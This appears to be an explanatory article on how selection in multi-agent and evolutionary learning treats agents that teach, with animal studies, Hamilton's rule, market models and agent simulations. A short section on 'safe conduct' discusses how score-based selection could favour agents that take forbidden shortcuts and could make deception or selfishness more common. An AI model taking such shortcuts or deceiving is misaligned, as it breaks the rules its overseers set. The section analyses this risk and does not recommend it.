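# Selection for agents that pass on knowledge in multi-agent and evolutionary learning

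## What teaching and selection mean in a population of learning agents

AI developers often train many agents together. An agent is any program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a simulated robot, a player in a computer game, or a language model working through a task. In multi-agent learning, several agents learn in a shared environment. Evolutionary learning repeatedly copies and alters the better agents. In either setting, one agent may learn something that the others have not. That knowledge may spread or be lost, depending on whether the agent passes it on and whether the training scheme keeps agents that do.

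A population is a set of agents that someone trains, runs or selects together. A generation is the population in one round, after which some agents stay or leave copies and others are replaced. The survey *Bridging Evolutionary Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the steps that all evolutionary algorithms share. The algorithm starts with a set of individuals, which can be lists of numbers or neural networks, and scores each one on the task. It picks parents, typically the highest scorers, and produces offspring from them with some variation. Then it scores the offspring and selects the individuals that form the next generation.

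Engineers usually use "fitness" to mean an agent's task score. Biologists use it to mean something closer to the number of successors an individual leaves. The biologists' sense is more useful for this subject because it assigns zero fitness to even the agent with the best task score if nobody copies or keeps that agent.

### Three processes that go by the name of selection

The evolutionary algorithm is one of them. It compares whole agents, copies some and drops the rest.

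Reinforcement learning works inside a single agent. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to collect more reward over time. When the policy is a neural network, the training algorithm usually adjusts it by gradient descent, shifting the network's parameters slightly to make rewarded actions more probable. This process makes some behaviours more common and others less common, without copying or discarding any agents.

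In multi-agent reinforcement learning several agents do this at once, and the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out why that is harder. From the standpoint of agent *i*, the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after its own action *aᵢ* is

P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ_{a₋ᵢ} P(s′ | s, a_i, a₋ᵢ) · Π_{j≠i} π_j(a_j | o_j)

where *a₋ᵢ* stands for the actions of all the other agents, *π_j* for the policy of agent *j* and *o_j* for what that agent observes. Whenever the others learn, their policies change, and so does the world that agent *i* faces. A teacher acts on exactly these terms: it alters the other agents' policies, and any effect on its own reward arrives later and by way of what they do.

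The second difficulty the tutorial describes is credit assignment. If three drones jointly improve a communications network and the team receives one reward, the reward does not show how much each drone contributed. Teaching makes credit assignment harder because a teacher's contribution appears in another agent's actions.

*Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) combines evolution with reinforcement learning, starting with 150 agents. Each agent trains by reinforcement learning for 1,000 episodes, and the experimenters then average its reward over 100 new ones. The 15 best become parents. Their offspring inherit, with changes, the parent's network structure, learning settings and weights from before training, but nothing that the parent learned. Researchers call this Baldwinian evolution. In this experiment, gradient training selects behaviours within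 each lifetime, while evolution selects agents that start well placed to learn.

The third process needs no algorithm, because developers decide which models to release, copy or retire, and users decide which to keep using. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likens gradient descent to the development of a single organism, and these choices to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. It describes gradient descent as the most salient pressure on today's most powerful systems, but says the pressure from developers and users replacing models could become more important in future.

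*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) simulates that third process on a small scale. Twelve language-model agents play a game in which they can give resources to one another. The six that end up with the most resources stay, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The simulation runs for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes say the change between generations could represent either users abandoning agents that do worse than their peers or providers changing the prompts or underlying models of agents that underperform. They concede that real model releases and user decisions are not synchronized in this way.

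Vallinder and Hughes also list three requirements for any such process to count as evolution: variation among the agents, transmission of ideas or behaviours from one agent to another, and selection, meaning that some ideas or behaviours spread more readily than others. The variation in their simulation comes from the randomness with which a language model picks its words.

### Teaching, and how it differs from imitation

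The standard definition of teaching comes from the study of animals. Caro and Hauser (1992), in *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?*, wanted a test that an observer could apply without guessing at what the teacher has in mind. An individual teaches if it meets three conditions:

1. It changes its behaviour only in the presence of a naive learner.
2. It pays some cost for this, or at least gets no immediate benefit.
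3. As a result the learner acquires knowledge or a skill earlier, faster or more efficiently than it otherwise would, or acquires something it would not have learned at all.

The definition doesn't require the teacher to intend to teach or to understand what the pupil knows. Many psychologists require intent, and *The cultural evolution of teaching* calls their definition "mentalistic" and Caro and Hauser's "functional". The functional definition is the practical choice for software because an experimenter can check all three conditions from behaviour and scores.

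*Lessons from animal teaching* (Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues, 2008) reviews two animal cases that show how much teaching can happen without understanding. In one, an ant (*Temnothorax albipennis*) that knows where food is leads a nest-mate there, running ahead quickly only after the follower has tapped it with its antennae. The trip takes the leader about four times as long as going alone, but the follower finds the food much sooner than it would by searching. Leaders sometimes carry a nest-mate to the food instead, which is quicker, but the carried ant usually travels upside down and facing backward and almost certainly doesn't learn the route. This is good evidence that the slower method exists because it teaches the route.

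Adult meerkats give young pups dead scorpions, then live ones with the sting removed, then intact ones. They respond mainly to a pup's begging call, which changes with age, rather than judging how skilled the pup is. When experimenters played the calls of older pups to groups with young ones, the adults brought live prey that the pups could not handle. The lessons still work, and pups that got extra practice on live, stingless scorpions later outperformed siblings that had received dead ones.

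Biologists still disagree about exactly what the definition should cover. In *Teaching can teach us a lot*, Thornton and McAuliffe (2012) addressed Byrne and Rapaport's objection that it is too restrictive. Hoppitt and colleagues accept the definition but think its cost condition imperfectly separates teaching from other behaviour. A parent that feeds its young incurs a cost and may pass on a taste for certain foods, but feeding could have evolved only to nourish them. In such cases, Hoppitt and colleagues ask for evidence that selection has modified the behaviour to promote learning.

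Imitation, in the broad sense, is learning by observing an agent that is simply doing its own task. (Biologists often reserve the word for copying a novel action and call the wider category inadvertent social learning.) *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (Whiten and Rutz, 2025) mostly surveys research on this kind of learning. For example, guppies that don't know where food is find it by following fish that do. The follower's experience is much like that of an ant on a guided run. The only difference is that the fish being followed does not change its behavior for the follower.

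Distillation, a common machine learning technique, trains one model on the outputs of another. Researchers call the models "teacher" and "student", but by Caro and Hauser's test ordinary distillation is imitation, because the first model produces the same outputs it would for any user and the developer handles the training. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), a paper on how reinforcement learners can build up skills over generations, also classes repeated distillation from one generation to the next as a hand-designed imitation technique. Distillation would become teaching if the first model changed its outputs because a student was going to learn from them, and gave something up to do so.

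### Which way knowledge travels

Genes mostly pass from parent to offspring, but learned behaviour has more routes. Vertical transmission is from parents to their offspring, oblique transmission is from other members of the older generation to the young, and horizontal transmission is between members of the same generation. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) traces the mathematics of these routes to two models that Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published in 1973.

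*Context congruence* notes that many researchers count oblique transmission as vertical, using "vertical" for anything that passes from one generation to the next. This looser usage suits artificial agents, whose parentage is often unclear. In the simulation by Vallinder and Hughes, for example, a new agent reads the strategies of all six survivors and descends from none of them in particular. Where descent is clear, an agent and all the agents copied or modified from it form a lineage.

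The two routes differ in timing, which strongly affects which behaviours last. Horizontal transmission happens within a generation, before selection. In schemes like that of Vallinder and Hughes, vertical transmission happens after selection, and only survivors take part. In such a scheme, a behaviour whose carriers lose every round can therefore persist only by spreading to other agents before its carriers are eliminated.

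### Ten agents and one teacher

Suppose ten agents each score 10 on a task. One of them teaches the other nine, which lowers its own score to 9 and raises each of theirs to 12. The mean score rises from 10 to 11.7. If selection keeps the top five agents, all five will be pupils, and the teacher will be removed even though it produced the whole improvement.

A gentler rule only slows this down. In the models in Loverdo and Viciana's *Cultural transmission and biological markets*, each strategy's share of the next generation is proportional to its current numbers multiplied by its fitness. If the scores count as fitness, the teacher's expected share falls from 10% to 9/117, about 7.7%, and keeps falling in later rounds.

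Teaching lowers the teacher's rank mainly by raising its rivals' scores. Even if the teacher lost no points by teaching, it would have 10 against the others' 12, and the top-half rule would still remove it. Any rule that ranks agents against one another penalises helping rivals, even when the helper loses nothing. Gradient training on each agent's own reward does not penalise such help, because an action that leaves the agent's reward unchanged gets neither stronger nor weaker on average. Under this kind of training, teaching dies out only because the teacher loses 1 point by doing it. Developers and users will drop the teacher if they compare individual scores, but if they compare whole teams they will prefer the team at 11.7 to one at 10.

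If *k* of the ten agents teach on the same terms and the benefits add up, each teacher scores 7 + 2*k* and each non-teacher 10 + 2*k*, a difference of 3 points however many agents teach. If all ten teach, each scores 27, but an agent that then stops teaching rises to 28 while the others fall to 25. Loverdo and Viciana compare the free-rider problem of teaching to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each individual does best when the others teach and it does not, so that, all else being equal, a population capable of teaching should end up with no teaching.

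A population can also keep a taught skill while losing the habit of teaching. If the five survivors pass on what they have learned, the next generation starts with the better skill but has no agent that teaches. Under Baldwinian inheritance, as in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, it would start without the better skill as well.

The example assumes that the teacher gets nothing back and that its own score alone decides its future. Schemes that favour teachers change one of those assumptions:

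- Relatedness. If the pupils carry the same disposition to teach, their survival preserves it even when the teacher itself goes. Hamilton's rule states how closely related they must be for a given cost and benefit.
- Payment by learners. If each of the nine pupils hands 0.3 points to the teacher, all ten agents end on 11.7, and any higher price puts the teacher ahead.
- Reward for the student's progress. The pupils gained 18 points between them, and a developer who credits the teacher with more than a sixth of that gain lifts it above them.
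- Group reward. If every agent receives the group's mean, teaching raises the teacher's own reward from 10 to 11.7. A ranking within the group then has ten equal scores to work with and cannot single the teacher out for keeping.
- Credit for successors. The developer judges an agent by how well the agents that come after it perform, so that a lesson can count in its favour after its own run has ended.

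### Safe conduct as a second case

Teaching benefits others but lowers the teacher's own score. Safe conduct, which means keeping to rules, limits and cooperative norms when breaking them would raise the task score, can do the same. If the teacher is replaced by an agent that refuses a forbidden shortcut worth 3 points while the other nine take it, that agent has 10 points to their 13, and the top-half rule removes it. Gradient training that rewards the score would push each agent towards the shortcut even without rivals.

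*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* raises the related worry that selfishness, deception or vengefulness could become more common in AI systems if developers select the systems on performance relative to other agents, or give them directly opposed objectives. The argument relies on what evolution plausibly did to humans, so it gives a reason to look for the effect but no estimate of its size.

Two questions about safe conduct are whether it persists over generations or through further training, and whether it spreads to agents that lacked it. Persistence and spread both depend on selection and transmission, and the Price equation separates their contributions to the change in a trait's average. Selection and transmission can work in opposite directions. An agent that lowers its own score by correcting a peer is teaching by Caro and Hauser's definition, and the peer may keep following the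 rule long after selection has removed the agent that corrected it. A shortcut can spread the same way, from an agent that exploits it to one that would never have found it alone.

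## When natural selection favours teachers

A disposition to teach can spread despite its cost if the pupils who benefit are likely to carry the same disposition. The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the condition in 1964. A costly act of help spreads when

r · b > c

The helper loses c in fitness, the recipient gains b, and r is their relatedness, which is roughly how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to share the helper's genes. Relatedness is one half between parent and child and one eighth between first cousins.

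In teaching, b is smaller than the value of the knowledge, because the pupil might have picked it up anyway. If the knowledge is worth V, and teaching raises the pupil's chance of learning it from p₀ to p₁, the rule becomes

r · V · (p₁ − p₀) > c

Suppose the knowledge is worth 10 to the pupil, the teacher loses 1 by teaching, and their relatedness is one half. Selection then favours teaching only if it raises the pupil's chance of learning by more than 0.2. Raising the chance from 0.90 to 0.95 gives the pupil an expected gain of 0.5. Weighted by relatedness, this counts as 0.25, which is less than the teacher's loss. Raising the chance from 0 to 0.05 gives the same result. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.7 gives the pupil 5, which counts as 2.5, so selection favours teaching. For a first cousin, whose relatedness is one eighth, the same lesson counts as 0.625, so selection doesn't favour it.

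Hoppitt and colleagues argue that the rule explains the odd distribution of teaching across species. Ants, bees and meerkats appear to teach, yet in 2008 the researchers listed chimpanzees among the animals that do not. Chimpanzees learn so well by watching that lessons would usually add little. Observers have since found an exception that also fits the rule. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes chimpanzee mothers giving their offspring tools for termite fishing, a valuable skill that is hard to learn alone.

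### How difficult the knowledge has to be

Unlike the work described so far, *The Evolution of Teaching* (Fogarty, Strimling and Laland, 2011) does not assume that a teacher always has something to teach. Its model has one infinite, well-mixed population with two genetic types, teachers and non-teachers. Each individual has a single role model, and r sets how often the two share a type by descent. An individual can learn a useful piece of information on its own with probability A. If its role model has the information, it can also learn it by imitation, with probability S, or by being taught, with a higher probability T, if the role model is a teacher.

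Having the information multiplies fitness by w, a number above 1. Teachers who have it then lose a little to the time that lessons take, which multiplies their fitness by k, just under 1. Every teacher, informed or not, also pays a small fixed cost f for the mental equipment. While teachers are rare and a share i of the population is informed, the condition for them to increase rearranges to

r · i · (T − S) · (wk − 1) > (A + iS) · w(1 − k) + f

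The left side is what teachers gain from having teachers as role models more often than non-teachers do. The right side is the time cost for those who would have learned anyway, plus the fixed cost. When information is easy to learn, T − S is small and A + iS is large, which lowers the left side and raises the right. When information is very hard to learn, i is small, so few teachers have anything to pass on.

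The table shows this calculation for values from one of Fogarty and colleagues' graphs (T = 0.9, r = 0.5, k = 0.915, f = 0.01). The calculation assumes that A and S are equal.

| A and S, each | Share informed before teaching (w = 1.5) | Teachers' net advantage if w = 1.5 | Teachers' net advantage if w = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (hard) | 8% | −0.004 | +0.005 |
| 0.20 (middling) | 36% | +0.002 | +0.034 |
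| 0.40 (easy) | 79% | −0.028 | +0.005 |

When the information raises fitness by a tenth, teachers cannot gain at any difficulty. When it raises fitness by half, they gain only at middling difficulty, and at three quarters they gain in all three rows. Fogarty and colleagues conclude that teaching should be rare and specific unless the information is very valuable. They point out that meerkats teach pups how to handle prey but not which foods to eat. In their model, teachers either fail to spread or take over completely, so no mixture of the two types lasts.

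Fogarty and colleagues' explanation of why hard skills go untaught is weaker than their explanation for easy ones, because it depends on the fixed cost, f. As information gets rarer, the gain from teaching and its time cost shrink together, while f stays the same. If f were zero, selection would favour teachers in the top row even at w = 1.5. Fogarty and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers comparing species can set f to zero in most cases.

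Human teaching covers far more than one skill, which they attribute to cumulative culture, in which people keep improving on what others learned before them. They add a second piece of information that refines the first, and pupils who have the first piece can try to learn the second from a new role model. In one example, both pieces are hard to acquire unaided (A and S are 0.05), the first doubles fitness, and the second multiplies it by a further six. Across most of the plausible values they tried, teachers have a larger advantage than in the one-step model, and that advantage grows faster as teaching becomes more reliable. The refinement also raises the share of the population that has the first piece before anyone teaches, so knowledge that would otherwise be too rare to teach becomes common enough. The extra advantage disappears when the second piece adds no value, so the second chance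 to learn can't be the cause.

The simulation in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* gives a similar result, but for cultural progress rather than the spread of teachers. Time spent teaching helped when the task was too hard for one individual to complete in the time available. On easier tasks, populations improved more by spending that time on innovation.

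Fogarty and colleagues argue that teaching needs its own theory, separate from the many existing models of cooperation, because knowledge differs from food or shelter. A teacher still has the knowledge after sharing it, and the pupil may be able to get it elsewhere. Each new teacher also adds to the stock of knowledge that other teachers can pass on, whereas in most models of cooperation the temptation to defect grows as cooperation becomes common.

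The single gene for teaching is an acknowledged simplification, and it may be badly wrong for humans. *The cultural evolution of teaching* argues that children learn to teach by taking part in lessons, using general abilities such as reinforcement learning instead of an inherited instinct for teaching. If so, genetic relatedness is the wrong measure of r for people. Hamilton's inequality would still be usable if r stood for how much more likely a pupil is than anyone else to share the teacher's disposition to teach, however they acquired it.

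### The evidence from ants and meerkats

The best-controlled animal study is Franks and Richardson (2006), *Teaching in tandem-running ants*. Leaders lose time, as the previous section described, but followers found the food more than a minute sooner than ants searching alone, according to Scientific American's *Teacher Ants Show Students the Way to Food*. The follower stops often and walks in loops, perhaps to memorise landmarks, while the leader waits for it. Followers then took a more direct route home than their leaders had taken before the run, and often became leaders themselves. Hoppitt and colleagues rate the evidence for route learning as only moderate, because nobody had yet tested whether followers find the place faster on a later visit.

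Franks told Live Science, in *Ant School*, that the leaders make this effort because the ants are very closely related nest-mates and it is good for the colony. Carrying a nest-mate is about three times as fast as leading it, so the extra time spent leading is a rough measure of what the colony invests in the follower's learning.

Leadbeater, Raine and Chittka (2006), in *Ants and the Meaning of Teaching*, object that the leader tells the follower where food is but doesn't teach it anything. They would reserve the word "teaching" for passing on skills, concepts, rules and strategies, which the learner can use in many situations. Hoppitt and colleagues reply that much of what human teachers do would then count as telling. The dispute matters little for Hamilton's rule, which needs only the value of what is learned and the change in the chance of learning it. However, a skill that works in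 many places will usually have a higher value, so selection can favour teaching it at a greater loss to the teacher's fitness.

The evidence of learning in meerkats is experimental. In *Teaching in Wild Meerkats*, Thornton and McAuliffe (2006) combined field observation with the playback and feeding tests already described. Science News Explores' *Feeding School for Meerkats* reports that the feeding test took just three days and that adults recapture escaped prey for the pup about a quarter of the time.

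Teaching seems to be only a small burden on meerkat helpers. Thornton (2008), in *Variation in contributions to teaching by meerkats*, found that younger helpers, which were still growing, taught less than older ones, as expected if teaching burdens them. But he found no effect of a helper's nutritional state, although this does affect other kinds of help in meerkats. Several helpers also share the work, which reduces the burden on each one.

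All this is consistent with Hamilton's rule but doesn't test it. None of these studies measured r, b and c together, and meerkat teachers may gain directly, since pups that hunt sooner need less feeding. Fogarty and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated immigrant males sometimes teach pups too, and suggest adding direct benefits to the model.

Teaching is most likely to evolve when teacher and pupil are close kin, and when it reduces the teacher's fitness only slightly but benefits the pupil greatly. Galef, Whiskin and Dewar (2005) therefore tested whether rat mothers teach their young what to eat, and found that they do not, despite demonstrable benefits. Conditions that favour teaching evidently don't guarantee that it will evolve.

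### When learners pay

People often teach others who are not their relatives, and Loverdo and Viciana doubt that kinship can explain it. They add that relatives have conflicts of interest, and that parents' knowledge may be out of date when the environment changes. In their account, pupils give teachers deference or services in return for lessons, and the two need not be related.

The idea comes from the theory of biological markets. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, explain that market-like situations arise wherever animals can choose their trading partners, because an animal may reject one deal when another partner offers a better one. Loverdo and Viciana apply this to teaching under the following assumptions:

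- An individual learner pays c and always discovers an innovation worth b.
- The environment changes so fast that the innovation is worthless a generation later, and pupils have no time to become teachers themselves.
- A learner can take up to N apprentices, at a total teaching cost of t.
- Each apprentice gets the full value b and pays a price m, which is worth g · m to the teacher.

On top of the same baseline fitness, a teacher with a full class earns b − c − t + N·g·m, and an apprentice earns b − m. If apprentices earned more, there would soon be too many of them, and those who offered a higher price would get the places. If teachers earned more, they would multiply and have to accept less. The two incomes are equal at

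m = (c + t) / (N·g + 1)

No apprentice will give up more than c, because it could learn alone by giving up that much. Teaching therefore persists only if t < N·g·c. The apprentice must also gain more from the skill than it gives up, so b must exceed m.

In one of Loverdo and Viciana's example simulations, b is 1, c is 0.8, t is 0.5, N is 2 and g is 1. The price is then 0.43, and teachers and apprentices each earn 0.57, while an individual learner without pupils would earn 0.2. In simulations of 200 individuals whose asking prices could change over the generations, the populations settled near the predicted values, with some fluctuation.

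Bystanders can watch the teacher without paying, but in Loverdo and Viciana's model these imitators change neither the price nor the number of apprentices per teacher. At the settings above, with imitation that loses nothing and room for five imitators around each learner, their formula gives a population of about 8% teachers, 17% apprentices and 75% imitators. Imitators are then so numerous that each has only a 57% chance of finding someone to watch, whereas apprentices pay for certain access, and all three roles earn the same 0.57.

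The market fails when knowledge is easy to get in some other way. If learning alone cost less than 0.25 in the example, no price that apprentices would accept could cover the teaching. Free imitation can also close the market once access to it is unlimited. Loverdo and Viciana's third model has a stable environment in which every newcomer can imitate the best performer and retain a fraction l of the skill's value. Competition among teachers drives the price down to t/g, and a newcomer pays only if

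t/g < (1 − l) · b

For a skill worth 10, of which imitation preserves 95%, nobody would pay more than 0.5.

High discovery costs hinder teaching less in a market than among kin, because fees can repay the discoverer. In the example, learning alone would be worthwhile at a cost of up to 2.5, two and a half times what the innovation itself yields. However, part of this contrast comes from the assumption that everyone who pays c makes the discovery, which rules out the shortage of informed teachers that limits the model of Fogarty and colleagues.

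Loverdo and Viciana therefore suggest that teaching may have come before complex culture and encouraged invention. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes Gergely and Csibra's opposite view, that culture first became too opaque for novices to work out by watching, and human teaching evolved in response. The models show that either order is possible, but they can't show which one happened.

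A more serious difficulty is that an apprentice might take the lesson and give nothing in return. Hammerstein and Noë note that animals have no binding contracts, so the terms of a trade must ensure that neither side gains by cheating. The market model assumes that apprentices reciprocate, and Loverdo and Viciana leave the question of how reliably they do so to later work. They also leave open what happens when learners honour someone whose prized knowledge is useless, in which case the rewards would favour teachers of the wrong things.

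They concede that access can't be controlled in this way for most learning by observation, and perhaps not even for most human learning, but in some cases it can. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* cites deep-sea fishermen in Hawaii before European contact, who told only close family where the good fishing grounds were, and lobstermen in Maine, who shared such locations with kin and with equally skilled colleagues. Both groups could control access, as the market model requires. But the Hawaiian fishermen favoured relatives, which looks more like Hamilton's rule than trade, and the lobstermen may have both favoured kin and traded.

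### Competition between groups

Teachers can also become more common because groups with many of them outgrow groups with few. In the previous section's example of ten agents, *k* of them teachers, each teacher scored 7 + 2*k* and each non-teacher 10 + 2*k*. If one such group has eight teachers and another has two, and each individual leaves offspring in proportion to its score, the teachers' share falls from 80% to 78% in the first group and from 20% to 16% in the second. But across both groups it rises from 50% to 56%, because the first group produces 236 offspring for every 134 in the second.

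This depends on how unevenly teachers are spread. With five in each group, their overall share would fall to 46%. The general condition is

F · B > C

where F is the fraction of the variation in teaching that lies between groups. B is what an individual gains when its group goes from having no teachers to having only teachers, and C is how far a teacher falls behind a non-teacher in the same group. Here B is 20 and C is 3, so F has to exceed 0.15.

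The better group must also be free to expand. If food or space held each group to ten members, the teachers' average share would drop to 47% despite the first group's higher output. Because the teachers' share falls inside every group, something must also keep renewing the differences between groups, such as a few similar individuals leaving to found a new one. Migration reduces these differences by mixing the groups.

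Sceptics doubt that wild populations often meet these conditions, since even moderate migration evens out the differences between groups. Defenders reply that groups of relatives stay different from one another. In such groups, F corresponds to relatedness and the inequality is a restatement of Hamilton's rule, so researchers dispute whether selection between groups is a separate cause.

In the case of teaching, the idea is still mostly a proposal. Fogarty and colleagues found that average fitness rises across the whole population once teaching has evolved. They suggested extending their model to several competing populations but did not do so. The idea would also be hard to test in the field. In meerkats, for example, a helper whose pupils survive goes on to live in a larger group and may benefit from its size, so the same extra pups could count as an advantage to the group or to the teacher.

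## Copying the best performers, within and across generations

In most schemes for spreading knowledge among artificial agents, the agents or the experimenters compare scores, and the lower scorers learn from the higher ones. These schemes don't rely on kinship, and the top agent gets no reward for being copied. It usually acts as it would have alone, so the others are imitating it, even where researchers call it a teacher.

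Such a scheme selects agents that are worth copying, whether or not they teach. An agent with a better method may stay ahead even while it slows down so that the others can follow each step. But once they have learned the method, the points it loses by slowing down put it last, and the others stop copying it. The population then keeps the skill but loses the habit of teaching it, as in the earlier example of ten agents.

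### Evolution with appointed teachers

Curran and O'Riordan, in *Cultural Evolution for Sequential Decision Tasks* (2004), evolved neural networks to play tic-tac-toe against a program that played perfectly after a random first move. Each of 100 networks played four games, and its fitness, from 0 to 32, depended on how long it avoided losing. A genetic algorithm bred the next generation from the fitter networks. They ran one version of the experiment with only this algorithm and another in which the fittest 10% of each generation also taught the next.

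Each teacher plays alongside ten pupils. At every move, both networks produce a signal in a "verbal" layer, and the training program adjusts the pupil's connections to bring its signal closer to the teacher's. After five rounds, the teachers die.

Averaged over 20 runs of 250 generations, the taught populations lost fewer games. The untaught ones levelled off at more than 150 losses per 400 games in each generation, while the taught ones fluctuated between 24 and 150. Curran and O'Riordan attribute the fluctuations to noise in the teaching, since one correction can activate a dormant output and abruptly change how a pupil plays. They didn't test randomly chosen teachers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the best players as teachers and how much from the extra training.

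No gene in this experiment affects whether a network teaches. The experimenters choose the top-performing tenth as teachers, then remove them whether or not their pupils have learned anything. Evolution can therefore improve how well the networks play, but it cannot favour those that teach well.

Marriott and Chebib (2014), in *The Effect of Social Learning on Individual Learning and Evolution*, let the time that agents spend on learning from one another evolve. Their agents have 50 units of time a day for gathering resources, reproducing, experimenting alone or meeting others. Each agent carries two sets of daily plans:

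- The inherited set never changes during the agent's life and passes, with mutations, to its offspring.
- The learned set starts as a copy of the inherited one, changes with experience, and determines what the agent does.

Marriott and Chebib simulated three populations of 50 agents for 10,000 days and averaged the results of 159 runs. At a meeting, every agent puts the five plans that gather the most resources for it into a pool, and all of them leave with the best five in the pool. An agent gets one "ticket" for every five resources it gathers and one for every unit of time it spends on reproducing, and each ticket raises its chance of becoming a parent.

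| | No learning | Learning alone | Learning alone and from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best daily yield in use, day 1,500 | 34 | 45 | 48 |
| Best daily yield of inherited plans, day 1,500 | 34 | 30 | 30 |
| Time for reproduction in inherited plans, end of run | 4 units | 2.75 units | 1.6 units |

Social learners did best in practice, but their inherited plans were worse than those of agents that couldn't learn. Learning hides genetic faults, so selection removes them more slowly.

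The last row of the table shows how shared plans can work as a second system of inheritance. Time spent on reproduction spreads an agent's genes by giving it more offspring, but it doesn't help spread a plan, because agents pick plans by yield and a plan with an hour for breeding yields less. The shared plans therefore lose their time for reproduction. Since agents act on learned plans, genes for frequent reproduction have little effect after an agent's first meeting, and selection for them weakens.

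The shared plan keeps time for meetings. Marriott and Chebib explain that an agent might do better by using that time to gather more, but its improved plan would be lost when it died, because only plans that include meetings reach other agents. This is an exception to the rule that copying by score ignores whether agents pass on what they know. It depends on agents copying the whole day's plan, including the meeting, and on the same action both giving and receiving plans. A newborn's inherited plan has about 2.5 units for meetings, compared with one in the adults' shared plan, so the young seek company more often, and at most meetings the adults act as instructors.

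Time for experimenting alone was less likely to last, and by the end a fifth to a quarter of the runs had lost it from the shared plan. This did little harm where resource sites never changed and the plan was already close to the best possible. In a changing environment, the same population could still have spread plans but would have lost much of its ability to find better ones.

### What the learner takes over

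The effect of a changing world is clearer in a study from McGill University. Montrey and Shultz (2010), in *Evolution of social learning strategies*, placed 2,304 agents on a grid, each searching one of four locations for food. One location is the richest 55% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. An agent gives each location a probability of being the generally best one, starting at 0.25. In every generation, newcomers learn from the previous occupant of their position and its four neighbours, using one of three strategies:

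- Imitation. The newcomer sees where the older agents search and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence.
- Imitation plus reinforcement. It also makes one observation of its own.
- Posterior passing. It has both kinds of evidence, and it starts from the older agents' probabilities instead of from 0.25.

In populations that only imitated, the first generation's observations were soon lost, and the probabilities drifted back to 0.25. With one fresh observation per generation, the probability of the correct location held steady at 0.37, according to the researchers' formula. Every newcomer started from the same assumptions, so knowledge did not build up. Under posterior passing, each generation added its evidence to all that came before, and the probability approached 1.

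Montrey and Shultz then mixed the three types in equal numbers and let them evolve. An agent that found the rich location was twice as likely to leave an offspring, which usually inherited its strategy. Posterior passers quickly filled most of the grid. The other types did better than they would have among their own type, because they could watch well-informed neighbours. Contact with these less-informed agents made the posterior passers do slightly worse.

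When the best location changed often enough, imitation plus reinforcement did better. An agent that starts by giving each of the four locations a probability of 0.25 has no outdated belief to overcome. But suppose a line of agents that pass on their posteriors gives the old location a probability of 0.999 and splits the remaining 0.001 among the other three. If one of those becomes the best, the line needs about 15 observations, on average, before it gives the new and old locations equal probability. At one observation per generation, that takes about 15 generations, or more if newcomers also watch elders who still search the old location.

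Montrey and Shultz say posterior passing can be viewed as teaching by explanation. In their model, though, selection acts on how the learner learns. The older agents lose nothing by passing on their probabilities and cannot withhold them. The result shows that selection can favour learners that accept explanations, but leaves open whether it would favour agents that make the effort to give them.

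### Whether the models have to be the best

Simulations of cultural evolution have often let only a small elite teach. In one by Alberto Acerbi and Domenico Parisi (2006), only the top 5% of each generation taught. Bourahla, Atencia and Euzenat (2022), in *Knowledge Transmission and Improvement Across Generations do Not Need Strong Selection*, tested whether this restriction is necessary.

The 40 agents look at objects with four features and choose one of six decisions for each, only one of which is correct. Half the agents die at the end of every period. Each newborn has two parents, which label a sample of objects for it using their own knowledge, right or wrong. After that, agents meet in pairs and compare their decisions on an object. If they disagree, one of them changes how it classifies objects to match the other's decision. The experimenters chose parents in one of three ways: the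 two highest earners had all the children, the chance of having children rose with earnings, or the choice was random.

When agents didn't revise their knowledge after meeting, choosing parents at random brought no improvement over the generations. Final accuracy, the share of objects that agents decide correctly, was 0.115 higher than with random choice when earnings influenced the choice, and 0.165 higher when only the top two bred. When agents did revise their knowledge, accuracy was higher under all three rules, and neither form of selection differed from random choice by more than about 0.01, well within the margin of error.

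Good decisions spread through the population during the meetings, so by the time the next parents are chosen, a random agent knows about as much as the best one. Selection has already happened among pieces of knowledge instead of among agents. A population whose members never change eventually agrees on everything, including its mistakes, and stops learning. New agents supply variety because their incomplete or faulty knowledge introduces new disagreements. Acerbi and Parisi had found the opposite arrangement, in which learning from peers supplied the variety and learning from the older generation did the selecting.

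Bourahla and colleagues show that a population doesn't need an elite of teachers. But success still influences who learns from whom, because when two agents disagree, their past rewards influence which of them gives way. They acknowledge this bias, and their result doesn't show that knowledge would improve without it.

They also varied how much parents pass on at birth. All the accuracies in this table come from runs with random parents.

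| Meetings per period | Newborns start with random knowledge | Parents label 40% of objects | Parents label 80% | Parents label all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 10,001 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 20,001 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 200,001 (no births) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Fuller instruction at birth helps a great deal when periods are short and agents have little time to learn from one another. Complete instruction seems to hurt when periods are longer, and Bourahla and colleagues suggest that faithful copying leaves too little variety for further progress. The evidence that it hurts is moderate. No agents are born in the bottom row, so its columns differ only by chance, yet they range from 0.81 to 0.86. The drop from 0.90 to 0.82 in the second row is larger than this, but the drop from 0.91 to 0.86 in the third is about the same size.

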